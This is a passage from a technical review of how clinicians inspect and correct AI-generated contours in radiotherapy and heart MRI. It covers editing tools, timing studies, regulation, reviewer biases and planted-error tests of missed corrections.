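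In *Clinical acceptance and dosimetric impact of automatically delineated elective target*, Koteva, Eiben and colleagues (2024) asked an oncologist to judge 342 automatic and 342 manual contours of the head and neck without knowing which was which. The oncologist wanted changes to 33% of the automatic contours and 4.4% of the manual ones. Three-quarters of the changes to automatic contours were minor.

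Koteva and colleagues compared plans made from automatic and manual contours in 13 patients. For structures that needed only minor changes, the median difference in dose was below 5% of the prescribed 65 Gy, about the same as for structures that needed none. They conclude that minor edits are unnecessary, but 5% of 65 Gy is 3.25 Gy, which could matter for an organ already close to its dose limit. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* found no difference in dose between plans with edited and unedited organs, and the edits took junior doctors about 10 minutes.

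Some editing is therefore probably wasted. The College warns against changing contours just to make them look hand-drawn. But a small average difference does not show which patient has the serious error, so inspection is still necessary.

Contouring software usually offers three manual tools. (Some newer systems also accept corrective clicks.)

- **Brush.** The user moves a circle over the image to add or erase tissue, or to push the border in or out. A brush suits local errors, such as a bulge into the neighbouring organ. Some brushes work in three dimensions and change several slices at once, which is faster but can alter slices the user is not looking at.
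- **Contour redraw.** The user draws a new line on one slice, replacing all or part of the old one. This works well if a long stretch of border is wrong.
- **Interpolation.** The user outlines the organ on some slices, and the software fills in those between.

A common form of interpolation uses the distance from each point to the outline, counted as negative inside the organ and positive outside. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are these distances on two outlined slices, then at a fraction $t$ of the way from the first to the second the software calculates

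$$D_t=(1-t)\,D_1+t\,D_2$$

and draws the contour where $D_t=0$. Halfway between two concentric circles with radii of 20 mm and 30 mm, the result is a circle with a radius of 25 mm. The formula uses only the two outlines and ignores the image between them. If the organ bulges or divides there, the interpolated contour will be wrong, so the user has to check the filled slices too.

Redrawing can be quicker than editing, partly because software can interpolate the contours between outlined slices. If an organ covers 60 slices and each needs 10 seconds of brush work, editing takes 10 minutes. Outlining every fourth slice and the last one takes 16 outlines. At 25 seconds each, that is under 7 minutes, which leaves about 3 minutes to check the interpolated slices. If only five slices are wrong, editing with the brush is much quicker. Redrawing also makes sense when the contour follows the wrong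 structure, because its border is not a useful starting point.

The time saved by correcting a contour instead of drawing it also depends on the organ. In *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025) timed physicians who corrected auto-contours in 11 lung cancer patients and drew contours by hand in 11 others. The right lung took a median of 35 seconds to correct and 375 seconds to draw. The oesophagus took 161 seconds to correct and 146 to draw, and the trachea and left bronchial tree also took slightly longer to correct. None of these three increases was statistically significant, and the two groups contained different patients, but correction did not save much time for these organs.

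The severity of an error does not reliably predict how long it will take to fix. The oncologist in the study by Koteva and colleagues averaged 87 seconds for a minor correction to an organ at risk and 64 seconds for a more serious one. Corrections to neck lymph nodes took over four minutes in either case.

### Where clinicians edit and how much they differ

In routine practice, most edits are small and a few are very large. Brouwer and colleagues compared the software's contours with those used for treatment in 103 patients in Groningen. The median change was below 2 mm for every organ, and edits tended to enlarge the contour. Therapists barely changed the brainstem contour, but they moved more than a third of the spinal cord contour by at least 10 mm, nearly all of it at the lower end. They made their largest edits near large tumours and where dental metal had badly distorted the image.

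Not all of these edits corrected software errors. The guideline told therapists to end the spinal cord at the third thoracic vertebra, or further down if the target required it, but some outlined it along the whole scan. Some also wrongly included the lips in the cheek lining. Measuring errors by the number of millimetres edited would count both as software errors.

One correction that therapists kept making, restoring part of the jawbone, was due to a software fault. Brouwer and colleagues traced it to a processing step that deleted small pieces not connected to the rest of the bone on a slice. The manufacturer's system no longer deletes these pieces.

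The amount of editing also varies between organs. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* reports that, by the end of the audit, clinicians left between 0% and 90% of contours unedited, depending on the organ.

Differences between editors are harder to measure because each patient normally has only one. In Groningen, three therapists checked 95 of the patients. One made a slightly wider range of changes than the others, but Brouwer and colleagues could not rule out that this therapist had harder cases.

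*Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (Simões, van der Velden and colleagues, 2026) added a test of quality. The abstract, for that year's congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), covers 195 head and neck patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and the five radiation therapists who edited the most cases. For four structures, the researchers measured editing as the added path length divided by the length of the final contour. For each therapist and structure, they picked the contours with the least, the median and the most editing, then showed all 60 to the five therapists without naming the editor.

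A therapist scored 3 for a structure if a colleague found all three of their contours acceptable. One therapist edited the left parotid gland significantly less than the others and averaged 2.2, the lowest score for that gland. Another edited the mouth cavity more than the others and also averaged 2.2. The lowest average overall was 1.8, for a therapist whose edits to the left submandibular gland varied greatly from place to place. The best-scoring therapist averaged 2.8 to 3.0 on every structure.

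Simões and colleagues conclude that both very light and very heavy editing are associated with lower acceptability. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few therapists with three contours per structure, and each therapist had different patients. The ratings also depend on who gives them. One therapist consistently marked down colleagues' contours and, when unsure, relied on clinical information such as the tumour's position or a possible operation. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat a low editing rate as a sign of good work.

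### Correction while the patient waits

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient on the treatment couch, adjust the plan to that day's anatomy and treat in the same visit. Someone has to correct the contours while the patient lies still and the bladder fills. Most of the studies below used Varian's Ethos system, which takes a CT scan with the treatment machine.

Ethos contours organs in two stages. It first outlines the organs that shift the target, such as the bladder and rectum, which Varian calls influencers. It then uses them to fit the target contour from the original planning scan to the new image. An uncorrected error in the bladder contour can carry over into the target contour, so staff correct the influencers first.

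In *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues, 2025), therapists corrected the influencers and physicians reviewed the targets in 613 prostate treatment sessions in Berlin. The bowel needed an intermediate or major correction in 74% of the sessions in which therapists assessed it, compared with 8% for the bladder.

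The team also tried using more influencers. With only the bladder and rectum as influencers, physicians corrected the target in 61% of sessions. With five influencers, including the prostate, the software built the target by adding margins to the corrected organs, and physicians corrected it in 11% of sessions. The physicians' median review time fell from 5.6 to 2.5 minutes, while the therapists' rose from 2.2 to 4.3. Total session time did not change significantly, so most of the saving for physicians came from giving therapists more to correct. The staff also used the five-influencer version last, when they had more practice.

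Contours can go out of date during a long correction. Kalinauskaite and colleagues estimate that a major correction adds 5.6 minutes. They also estimate that each minute between the first scan and the scan just before treatment multiplies the odds of visible movement in the target region by about 1.1, which compounds to about 2.6 over ten minutes. A reviewer therefore has to weigh a more exact contour against the chance that the anatomy may move while they correct it.

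At Amsterdam UMC, therapists lead the whole session. *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 744 sessions with 30 patients. Each therapist first completed ten supervised sessions. An oncologist and a physicist supervised each patient's first five sessions, and the oncologist checked the target contours from the next five afterwards. Therapists followed a traffic-light protocol for when to call for help.

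Therapists corrected a contour of the uterus, bladder or rectum if it was more than a few millimetres out. They had to correct the target contour only if the error reached beyond the target's safety margin, though they often corrected smaller errors too. Every patient needed corrections. Contour review took a median of 10 minutes out of 33 and was more closely linked to the length of the session than any other step. Barten and colleagues report good target coverage, but they calculated it from the contours the team had corrected during the session, so any error left in those contours would not show up in the dose figures.

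Other departments involve the physician more directly. *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,366 sessions in which the therapist radioed a physician to come to the console and review the contours. It also cites a bladder cancer workflow run by therapists alone, in which 16% of sessions still needed a physician or physicist. In the lung treatment described in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy*, physicists lead most sessions, but only the attending physician may change the target. When an attending physician does not lead the session, staff check the contours again later that day.

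Evidence that therapists can take over target contouring comes mainly from comparing them with oncologists. Williams, Mohajer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring*, found that trained therapists differed from each other about as much as oncologists did when outlining bladder targets. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of CTV contour adaptations by radiation therapists* found the same for the prostate, although the therapists took a median of 16 minutes. They had no earlier experience with target contours.

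Some corrections are unnecessary. Nelissen, Verbakel and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinical Implementation of Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Guided Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* that staff corrected the influencer, the breast itself, in 46 of 85 whole-breast treatment sessions. When the team repeated the process without an influencer for four patients, the targets needed no more editing than before. The team treated the last three patients without one.

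Other errors cannot be corrected during the session. *Body contour adaptation for weight‐loss and bolus for head and neck radiotherapy* points out that Ethos users cannot edit the outline of the body, which the software needs to calculate the dose. Some departments have had to cut away part of the patient's mask or repeat the planning scan.

### Checking a heart MRI

Reviewing a heart MRI involves different decisions because the result is a measurement. A cine MRI shows the heart beating in a stack of parallel slices. The software outlines the ventricles, and a cardiologist or radiologist checks the outlines before signing the report.

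The reader first confirms that the software has chosen the frames in which the heart is fullest and emptiest. The reader then decides which slices at the top of the stack still belong to the ventricle, because the heart shortens towards its tip as it contracts and a slice that showed ventricle may now show atrium. The reader also checks that the contour treats the small muscles inside the ventricle as the department's reference values require. The last check is to compare the volumes that the left and right ventricles pump out per beat. These should be nearly the same unless the patient has a leaking valve or an abnormal connection between the two sides, so a large difference without either condition suggests a contouring error.

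One wrong slice can change the result considerably. Suppose the left ventricle holds 150 ml when full and 60 ml when empty, which gives an ejection fraction of 60%. If the software wrongly includes a slice of atrium with an area of 10 cm² in the empty volume, and the slices are 10 mm apart, the extra slice adds 10 ml and the ejection fraction falls to 53%. This error of 7 percentage points is twice the average error that Fu and colleagues reported for their heart model. It can occur even when the contour on the extra slice follows the atrium's wall perfectly.

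### Who must review and who is responsible

NICE allows the NHS to use nine auto-contouring products while the companies collect more evidence, provided a trained healthcare professional reviews every contour and edits it as needed before treatment planning. This guidance concerns the original treatment plan. Lovell, Robinson and colleagues (2023) excluded adaptive radiotherapy systems from their assessment for NICE, *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning*, because experts expected these systems to need a separate evaluation.

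The College holds the professional who approves a contour ultimately responsible for its clinical use. This person is usually the clinical oncologist, but a department can delegate approval to a radiographer or dosimetrist under the UK's regulations on medical radiation. Using AI does not change the roles in those regulations. Anyone who approves auto-contours must maintain their manual contouring skills, since the software may fail or a patient may fall outside its scope.

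US regulators clear products for a stated use. For Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, that use requires other software in which users can review, edit and accept its contours. The product is therefore cleared to draft contours, and the hospital has to provide the software for correcting them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. High-risk systems include most medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

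A reviewer who is formally responsible for checking auto-contours may still not have enough time to do it. The College therefore asks departments to give clinicians dedicated time in their job plans to review and edit auto-contours.

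## Measuring the time that correction takes

The time a department needs to set aside for checking depends on how long it takes to turn an automatic contour into an approved one. Moran, Poole and Barrett (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* and found time savings of 35% to 84% compared with manual contouring. Some of this spread comes from differences in software and patients, and some from which steps the researchers timed.

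### What a fair comparison includes

With auto-contouring, someone has to do or wait for five things before the contours are ready for planning:

1. running the model (inference) and sending its contours to the planning system
2. opening the case
3. inspecting every contour
4. editing the contours that need it
5. checking the edits and approving the result

Someone contouring manually also has to open the case, check the contours and approve them, but draws the contours instead of inspecting and editing the AI's. A fair comparison times both methods between the same start and end points, for the same structures and to the same standard.

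Inference is the easiest step to time, but its duration is a poor measure of a clinician's workload. Of the 18 lung studies that gave an inference time, 14 left out the time needed to adjust the contours. Inference usually took 3.8 seconds to 1.6 minutes. Only nine of the 40 studies reported the total time to produce and edit the contours, which was 5.4 to 30 minutes for targets and 6.7 to 20 minutes for organs.

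Leaving out correction time can greatly exaggerate how much time a tool saves. *Clinical feasibility of deep learning-based auto-segmentation of target volumes and organs-at-risk* (Chung, Chang and colleagues, 2021) cites an older atlas-based tool for breast cancer that reduced segmentation time by 93% before correction and by 32% once correction was included.

The manual time can be unreliable too. In *Pelvic U-Net*, a study of 15 patients with anal cancer, correcting the model's outlines of the pelvic organs took 12 minutes per patient, compared with 40 minutes to draw them by hand. But the 40 minutes was estimated by two clinicians rather than timed. The 12 minutes also excluded the 4 minutes the model took to run, and including them would reduce the saving from 70% to 60%. The researchers report a 90% saving for cases that need no changes, but this counts only the running time and leaves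 out the time needed to inspect the outlines.

Studies should report computer time and clinician time separately. If the software finishes before anyone opens the case, its running time may delay planning but doesn't occupy the staff. In online adaptive radiotherapy, however, the patient and staff wait while the software runs.

The method of recording also affects the measured time. Readers who time themselves know that someone will look at the result, which may bias it. Screen recordings are more objective but take a long time to analyse. Timestamps from the planning system cover routine work, but the intervals between them also include phone calls and lunch breaks when a case was left open.

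A clinician who contours the same patient twice may be faster the second time because they remember the anatomy. To reduce this bias, researchers can randomise the order of the two methods or assign the methods to different clinicians.

### Savings in head and neck and lung cancer

Four studies timed clinicians both drawing contours by hand and correcting automatic ones:

- Chen, Lee and colleagues, in *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system* (2026), tested a GE Healthcare prototype on 50 head and neck patients in Taiwan. One of three oncologists both drew and edited the contours for each patient.
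- Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025), in *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring of organs*, had 11 dosimetrists in Norway each contour the same 20 head and neck patients by hand. Ten people then edited the software's contours.
- Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, recruited 55 patients at three hospitals in Beijing. Three residents, one from each hospital, used both methods in a randomised order.
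- Costin, Marcu and Marcu (2026), in *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, studied 50 head and neck patients in Romania. An oncologist and a physicist each drew the contours by hand, and the physicist edited the automatic ones.

The table gives mean times in minutes, except for Søbstad and colleagues, who reported medians.

| Study | Structures | By hand | With AI | Saving | Inference |
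|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Organs the model covered | 21.8 | 11.2 | 49% | Not recorded |
| Chen and colleagues | All organs | 35.3 | 24.7 | 30% | Not recorded |
| Søbstad and colleagues | 12 organs | 55 | 17 | 69% | Excluded |
| Han and colleagues | Lung target after surgery | 12.4 | 7.1 | 43% | Unclear |
| Han and colleagues | Organs in and near the chest | 30.7 | 13.4 | 56% | Unclear |
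| Costin and colleagues | 10 organs | 21.3 | 9.4 | 56% | Included |

Chen and colleagues' figures of 49% and 30% refer to the same saving of 10.6 minutes. The 49% figure measures the saving only on the organs that the prototype outlined. It did not outline the spinal cord, larynx, mouth cavity, brachial plexus or jaw joints, which took 13.5 minutes by hand with either method. The 30% figure includes that time, so it is more useful for planning staff time.

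In the Norwegian study, processing and importing the contours took a median of 10 minutes, measured in the first nine patients. Including this time reduces the saving from 38 minutes to 28, or from 69% to 51%. A department should include it only if the dosimetrist has to wait. The times with and without AI both include drawing the cochleas by hand, so the percentage saving on the other ten organs was slightly larger.

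Han and colleagues report separately that the model ran for 56 seconds on the target and 3.8 minutes on the organs. If their totals leave out this running time, adding it reduces the savings to 36% and 44%. The hospital where manual contouring was slowest saved the most time on organs, 26.9 minutes, compared with 15.8 and 20.9 minutes at the other two. All three readers were residents, and experienced oncologists who draw faster might save less.

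Costin and colleagues write their times as 21.20 and 9.25, meaning 21 minutes 20 seconds and 9 minutes 25 seconds. The physicist edited each automatic contour by comparing it with the finished manual one. In routine work there is no finished contour to copy, so deciding what to change would probably take longer.

Their software also outlined 29 organs that the hospital does not normally contour. Costin and colleagues used these outlines to estimate doses, but the editing time covers only the ten usual organs, at about 53 seconds each. At that rate, editing the other 29 would add 26 minutes, for a total of 35 minutes, well above the manual time for the original ten. Many of the extra organs are small or far from the tumour and might need less time. Still, a tool that outlines more organs can increase the total work even if it reduces the work per organ.

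Automatic segmentation may also save time for someone other than the person who approves the contours. At the Mayo Clinic in the US, a dosimetry assistant usually draws the organ contours and an oncologist revises them. In *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk* (2023), Lucido, DeWees and colleagues randomly assigned eight oncologists to revise contours drawn by either an assistant or a model, without telling them which. The study covered 20 patients, with up to 42 organs each, and the researchers measured the time from screen recordings.

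The assistants took an average of 2.3 hours to draw the contours, and the oncologists took 1.1 hours to revise them. Revising the model's contours took the oncologists 0.7 hours. Total staff time fell by 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 88%. The oncologists' time fell by 35%, but the interval ran from a 39% increase to a 91% reduction. The model clearly saved the assistants time, but the study was too small to show whether it also saved time for the oncologists.

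### A pilot compared with routine use

These studies all took place under research conditions. *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model* (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for the same breast cancer model in a pilot and then in routine use at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven. Five technologists and five oncologists took part in the pilot. In the routine study, which covered 60 patients, about 15 technologists checked the organs and seven oncologists checked the targets.

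The table gives mean times in minutes and seconds. The node levels are groups of lymph nodes in the armpit and above the collarbone.

| Structures | By hand (pilot) | AI and correction (pilot) | AI and correction (clinic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast only | Not measured | Not measured | 9:43 |
| Breast and node levels 1–2 | 35:53 | 13:50 | 21:00 |
| Breast and node levels 1–4 | 45:49 | 17:15 | 30:32 |
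| Heart, lungs, oesophagus, top of upper arm bone | 18:57 | 7:54 | 6:51 |
| The same organs and the thyroid | 15:33 | 9:31 | 8:13 |

For the largest set of targets, correction took 77% longer in the clinic than in the pilot, and the time saved compared with manual contouring fell from 62% to 33%. Only ten of the clinic patients in this group had timed contours, and their times varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the clinic mean is about 21 to 40 minutes. The lower end is still above the pilot mean, but the true saving could be much larger or smaller than 33%.

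Bakx and colleagues attribute part of the difference to information the oncologists did not have in the pilot. In the clinic, they could consult additional scans and the surgical and pathology reports to locate the affected lymph nodes. The clinic group also included more oncologists, with different levels of experience.

The 33% figure may be too low, because the manual times also come from the pilot. An oncologist contouring by hand in the clinic would have to read the same reports. If reading them explains the whole increase of 13 minutes 17 seconds and would take equally long with manual contouring, then manual contouring in the clinic would take 59 minutes 6 seconds, and the model would save 48%. The real saving is probably between 33% and 48%, if the differences between the oncologists had little effect.

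There are other reasons to expect pilots to overstate savings. Their participants are often the people most interested in the tool, and they may work without interruptions. Readers also have less reason to look up a doubtful lymph node when the contour will not be used for treatment. But a pilot can understate savings if it ends before staff have learned where the tool usually goes wrong.

Correcting the organ contours took slightly less time in the clinic than in the pilot, although the difference was not statistically significant. Bakx and colleagues suggest that the technologists trusted the model more and corrected less. But the technologists did not rate the contours any higher than before, so the shorter time might reflect practice or less careful checking.

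Savings in routine use can be smaller still. Dobson, Thomas and Guerro Urbano, in an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), used 11 months of timestamps from Guy's Cancer in London to compare contouring times before and after the introduction of AI. They left out entries of zero minutes and those over 300 minutes. Contouring for prostate cancer became significantly faster, but the means differed by only 0.17 to 0.27 standard deviations. If the times follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen case with AI would be faster than a randomly chosen case without it about 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

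Dobson and colleagues estimate that AI saved about three hours of clinician time a week in prostate cancer, or 9% of the planning workload, but they found no significant saving in gynaecological cancer. Changes in staffing or case mix can also affect the result of this kind of comparison.

### Geometric scores and the work of editing

Timing studies take a lot of work, so researchers often use geometric scores to judge how much correction a contour will need. These scores can be misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical applicability of automated liver parenchyma segmentation*, the automatic contours of 19 livers on MRI had a mean Dice of 0.954 with the corrected versions, but the median correction took 18 minutes. The physicist in the Romanian study needed about half that time for ten organs with Dice scores between 0.80 and 0.91. The liver covers many more slices than most head and neck organs,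 and the people correcting it were producing a reference standard, so they may have been unusually careful.

Five weeks later, they corrected the same livers again, this time starting from contours that a further processing step had refined. Their two corrected versions differed by about 3% in Dice, not much less than the 4.6% between the automatic and corrected contours. But the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance between the two corrected versions was 1.6 mm, compared with 14.5 mm between the automatic and corrected ones. The automatic contours therefore contained large local errors that barely affected Dice.

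Chen and colleagues directly compared geometric scores with clinicians' ratings. Their oncologists rated each automatic contour on a scale defined partly by expected editing time. A score of 5 or 4 meant no editing, 3 meant less than a minute, 2 meant less than five minutes and 1 meant more than five minutes. The table shows six of the 14 organs.

| Organ | Dice, automatic and manual | Mean rating | Dice, automatic and edited |
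|---|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.91 | 4.52 | 0.99 |
| Brainstem | 0.87 | 3.46 | 0.97 |
| Right lens | 0.76 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Optic chiasm | 0.44 | 2.44 | 0.55 |
| Pharyngeal constrictor muscle | 0.42 | 2.98 | 0.80 |
| Mandible | 0.41 | 3.58 | 0.98 |

The mandible had less than half the Dice score of the brainstem but a slightly higher rating. The software often left out the upper end of the mandible, near the jaw joint, and the oncologists changed little. Chen and colleagues point out that clinicians tolerate more variation in the mandible, and that the oncologists did not try to correct every error. The oncologists considered how far the organ was from the high-dose region and how serious a complication would be. This is sensible clinical practice, but it means part of the time saved came from accepting contours that differed substantially from the ones they drew by hand.

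Chen and colleagues also tested whether better geometric scores went with better ratings among contours of the same organ. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of patients:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs ranked alike}-\text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This simple version ignores ties. A value of 1 means that the score and the rating always rank patients in the same order, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. The strongest correlation was 0.42 in size, for the Hausdorff distance of the right optic nerve. At that value, the score and the rating would agree on which contour is better in about 71% of pairs. Only 4 of the 28 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

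The weak correlations are partly expected. The Dice scores for the eyes, for example, hardly varied between patients, so they could not explain much of the variation in ratings. Only one oncologist rated each contour, and nobody had validated the rating scale. Even so, the results give little support for using Dice or Hausdorff distance to predict whether a particular contour will need editing.

A fixed Dice threshold is no more reliable. For breast targets, *Validation of different automated segmentation models for target volume contouring* calculated the Dice value above which a contour needed at most minor corrections, which was 0.86, 0.85 and 0.82 for three different models. Wong, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, note that salivary glands have no accepted Dice threshold and consider correction time more informative than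 inference time. Even added path length does not account for the time spent inspecting a contour and deciding whether to change it.

### When editing takes longer than drawing afresh

Suppose an organ covers $N$ slices, of which $n$ need correction. Let $c$ be the time to inspect one slice, $e$ the time to edit and recheck a wrong slice, and $M$ the time to contour the organ by hand, including the final check. The tool saves time if

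$$Nc+ne<M\quad\Rightarrow\quad n<\frac{M-Nc}{e}$$

In the earlier example of an organ on 60 slices, drawing 16 outlines and interpolating the rest took 400 seconds. Checking every slice for 3 seconds brings the manual time to 580 seconds. Inspecting an automatic contour at the same rate takes 180 seconds. If each wrong slice needs 10 seconds of editing and another 3 seconds of checking, the break-even point is

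$$n=\frac{580-180}{13}\approx 31$$

The tool therefore saves time if 30 slices or fewer are wrong, which is half of the organ.

The reviewer faces a different choice, because the inspection is already done. Redrawing the organ would take another 580 seconds, while editing takes 13 seconds per wrong slice, so editing is faster for up to 44 wrong slices. If between 31 and 44 slices are wrong, editing is still faster than redrawing, although drawing the contour by hand from the start would have been faster than inspecting and editing it. With 45 or more, redrawing is faster, and the 3 minutes of inspection have been wasted. These times are illustrative, and a department would need to measure its own.

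Contours that reviewers discard also reduce the average saving. Let $q$ be the share of contours they discard and redraw, and $R$ the average time they spend on an automatic contour before accepting or discarding it. The average total is $R+qM$, so the tool saves time only if

$$R<(1-q)M$$

In Eindhoven, the oncologists rated 40% of the contours of the nodes above the collarbone as unusable as a starting point. If they redrew all of these, the model would save time on this structure only if the average time spent on the automatic contours, including the rejected ones, was less than 60% of the manual time. A department could turn the tool off for such a structure and keep it for the others. It might do the same for the oesophagus, which took slightly longer to correct than to draw in the study by Delopoulos and colleagues.

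The break-even point also depends on how fast someone draws. In Norway, manual contouring took between 17 and 151 minutes per patient, and the median review took 17 minutes. A dosimetrist who can draw all the organs in 17 minutes would save no time if the review took the median time, and would lose 10 minutes if they had to wait for the software. The fastest manual case may also have been easy to review, so the loss might be smaller.

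Better contours reduce $n$, and faster editing tools, such as click-based correction, reduce $e$, but neither reduces the inspection time $Nc$. In the example with 60 slices, even a perfect contour takes 3 minutes to inspect, so the tool can save at most 69% of the manual time unless the reviewer can safely inspect some slices more quickly or skip them.

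## Testing how many errors reviewers miss

Timing studies do not show whether reviewers saved time by checking less carefully, so a department also has to measure missed errors.

### How a wrong contour gets through

Automation bias and anchoring bias both lead reviewers to correct too little.

**Automation bias** comes from trusting the software more than the evidence in the scan. Suppose a tumour has pushed the oesophagus to the left, but the software has drawn the oesophagus in its usual place. The reviewer notices that the tissue inside the contour looks odd but approves the contour because the software was right in the last 50 patients. Trust can also shorten the inspection. A reviewer who has never seen the software miss the lower end of the rectum may stop scrolling that far.

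**Anchoring bias** occurs when the starting contour influences the reviewer's correction, whether a person or an AI drew it. For example, the back edge of a prostate contour might be 6 mm too far forward. The reviewer sees that the contour is too small and moves the edge back by 2 mm, where it looks reasonable. The hospital's records show a correction, but the edge is still 4 mm too far forward. The same reviewer might have put it in the right place on an image with no contour.

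A study could separate the two biases by telling some reviewers that a colleague had drawn the contour, which should weaken automation bias but not anchoring bias. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) raise a third explanation for the light editing in their own results. Clinicians may see an error and deliberately leave it because they consider the contour good enough. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest interviewing clinicians after contouring to find out which explanation applies.

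### Why a test needs planted errors

A hospital's records contain the software's contour and the approved one, so they show what the reviewer changed but not which errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the software makes 100 clinically relevant errors in a year and reviewers correct 70 of them. The records would show 70 corrections, the same as if the software had made only 70 errors and reviewers had caught them all. A second reviewer may find some of the other 30, but starts from the same contour and can miss the same errors.

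Experts can instead redraw the contours without seeing the software's version. This can reveal errors that everyone missed, but it takes a lot of work. If 2% of patients have a serious error, redrawing the contours for 100 patients would reveal about two such errors, too few to estimate how often reviewers miss them. Small differences from the experts' contours may also be ordinary disagreement between clinicians.

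In a planted-error test, researchers put known errors into the contours before review and count how many remain afterwards. Radiotherapy researchers had already used this method for whole treatment plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted plans with simulated errors into the meetings where physicians review each other's patients.

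### The OSAIRIS evaluation

In *OSAIRIS*, Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025) applied the method to auto-contours. OSAIRIS is an open-source model that outlines organs at risk in the head and neck and in the male pelvis. Its developers evaluated it in a hospital while turning it into a medical device, measuring geometric accuracy, time, clinicians' opinions and missed errors.

OSAIRIS saved 5.4 minutes (36%) per prostate case and 30.3 minutes (67%) per head and neck case, which implies that contouring took about 15 and 45 minutes by hand, and about 10 and 15 minutes with OSAIRIS.

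Of the geometric measures, the Hausdorff distance correlated best with editing time, ahead of Dice. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.70. Kendall's tau was 0.52, meaning that the contour with the larger Hausdorff distance took longer to edit in about 76% of pairs. This is stronger than any correlation Chen and colleagues found between a geometric score and clinicians' ratings of a single organ, but ratings are a less direct measure than recorded time, and a correlation is easier to obtain when the contours vary more in quality. Editing time doesn't reflect errors that clinicians overlooked.

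Clinicians then rated contours without knowing where they came from, and they did not rate expert contours more highly than the AI's. In the study by Koteva and colleagues, by contrast, an oncologist wanted changes to far more automatic contours than manual ones. Differences in the software and structures may partly explain this. But a contour that looks acceptable to a blinded rater may still be in the wrong place.

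Constantinou and colleagues planted errors in the software's output to test whether clinicians would notice and correct them. They call this "Mystery Shopping", after the practice of sending people into shops posing as customers to check the service. After editing, 28% of the head and neck errors and 19% of the prostate errors remained. The researchers conclude that anchoring bias was present and that it seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

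Clinicians therefore caught most of the errors but missed between about one in five and one in four. Head and neck cases had both the larger time saving and the higher miss rate. This could mean that reviewers miss more errors when they work faster, but the two regions also differ in the number and size of their organs. Miss rates also depend on how obvious the planted errors are, so these percentages may not apply to another product's errors.

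### What a department's own test should include

Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests keeping a set of badly auto-contoured cases to train new users, and a department could take its planted errors from that set. The department would need to run the test on scans from patients who have finished treatment, or remove the errors before anyone uses the contours to plan treatment.

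Tests should use the staff who check contours in routine work. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues put errors into an automated contouring and planning process at the points where staff had to act. Staff detected a high share of errors at several key steps, but none at the step where they uploaded and approved the contours. The people doing that step had not been trained to check contours.

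The test also needs contours without planted errors, to count false alarms. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, reviewers checked automatically generated plans for wrong safety margins around the target. They often flagged plans that had no error. A reviewer who changes everything will remove many planted errors but may spoil good contours and save no time.

Planting many errors makes the test more efficient but less realistic. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast imaging study in which the AI was wrong in 30% of cases, far more often than a product in clinical use. Reviewers who see that many errors may become suspicious and check more carefully than usual, which would make the test underestimate the miss rate.

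Planting more errors makes the estimated removal rate more precise. If reviewers remove 36 of 50 planted errors, the rate is 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%. If they remove 144 of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 65% to 78%. Both intervals assume that each error is removed or missed independently of the others. If a few reviewers handle all the errors, the real uncertainty is larger, because one careless reviewer can miss many of them.

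### How much of an error remains after editing

Counting errors only as removed or missed leaves out partial corrections. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured partial corrections at University Hospital Essen, using errors that software had actually made.

The researchers took pairs of scans from treatment sessions for bladder cancer, one from before the team adapted the plan and one from after. Software transferred the target contour from the first scan to the second in three ways. Two methods used AI contours of the bladder and rectum to deform the target contour to fit the new anatomy, and the third copied it unchanged. The researchers then chose 13 patches of the target's surface where the two deforming methods differed by more than 5 mm. All the patches lay near landmarks, such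 as bone or calcium deposits in the prostate, so the researchers could work out the correct position without relying on a reviewer.

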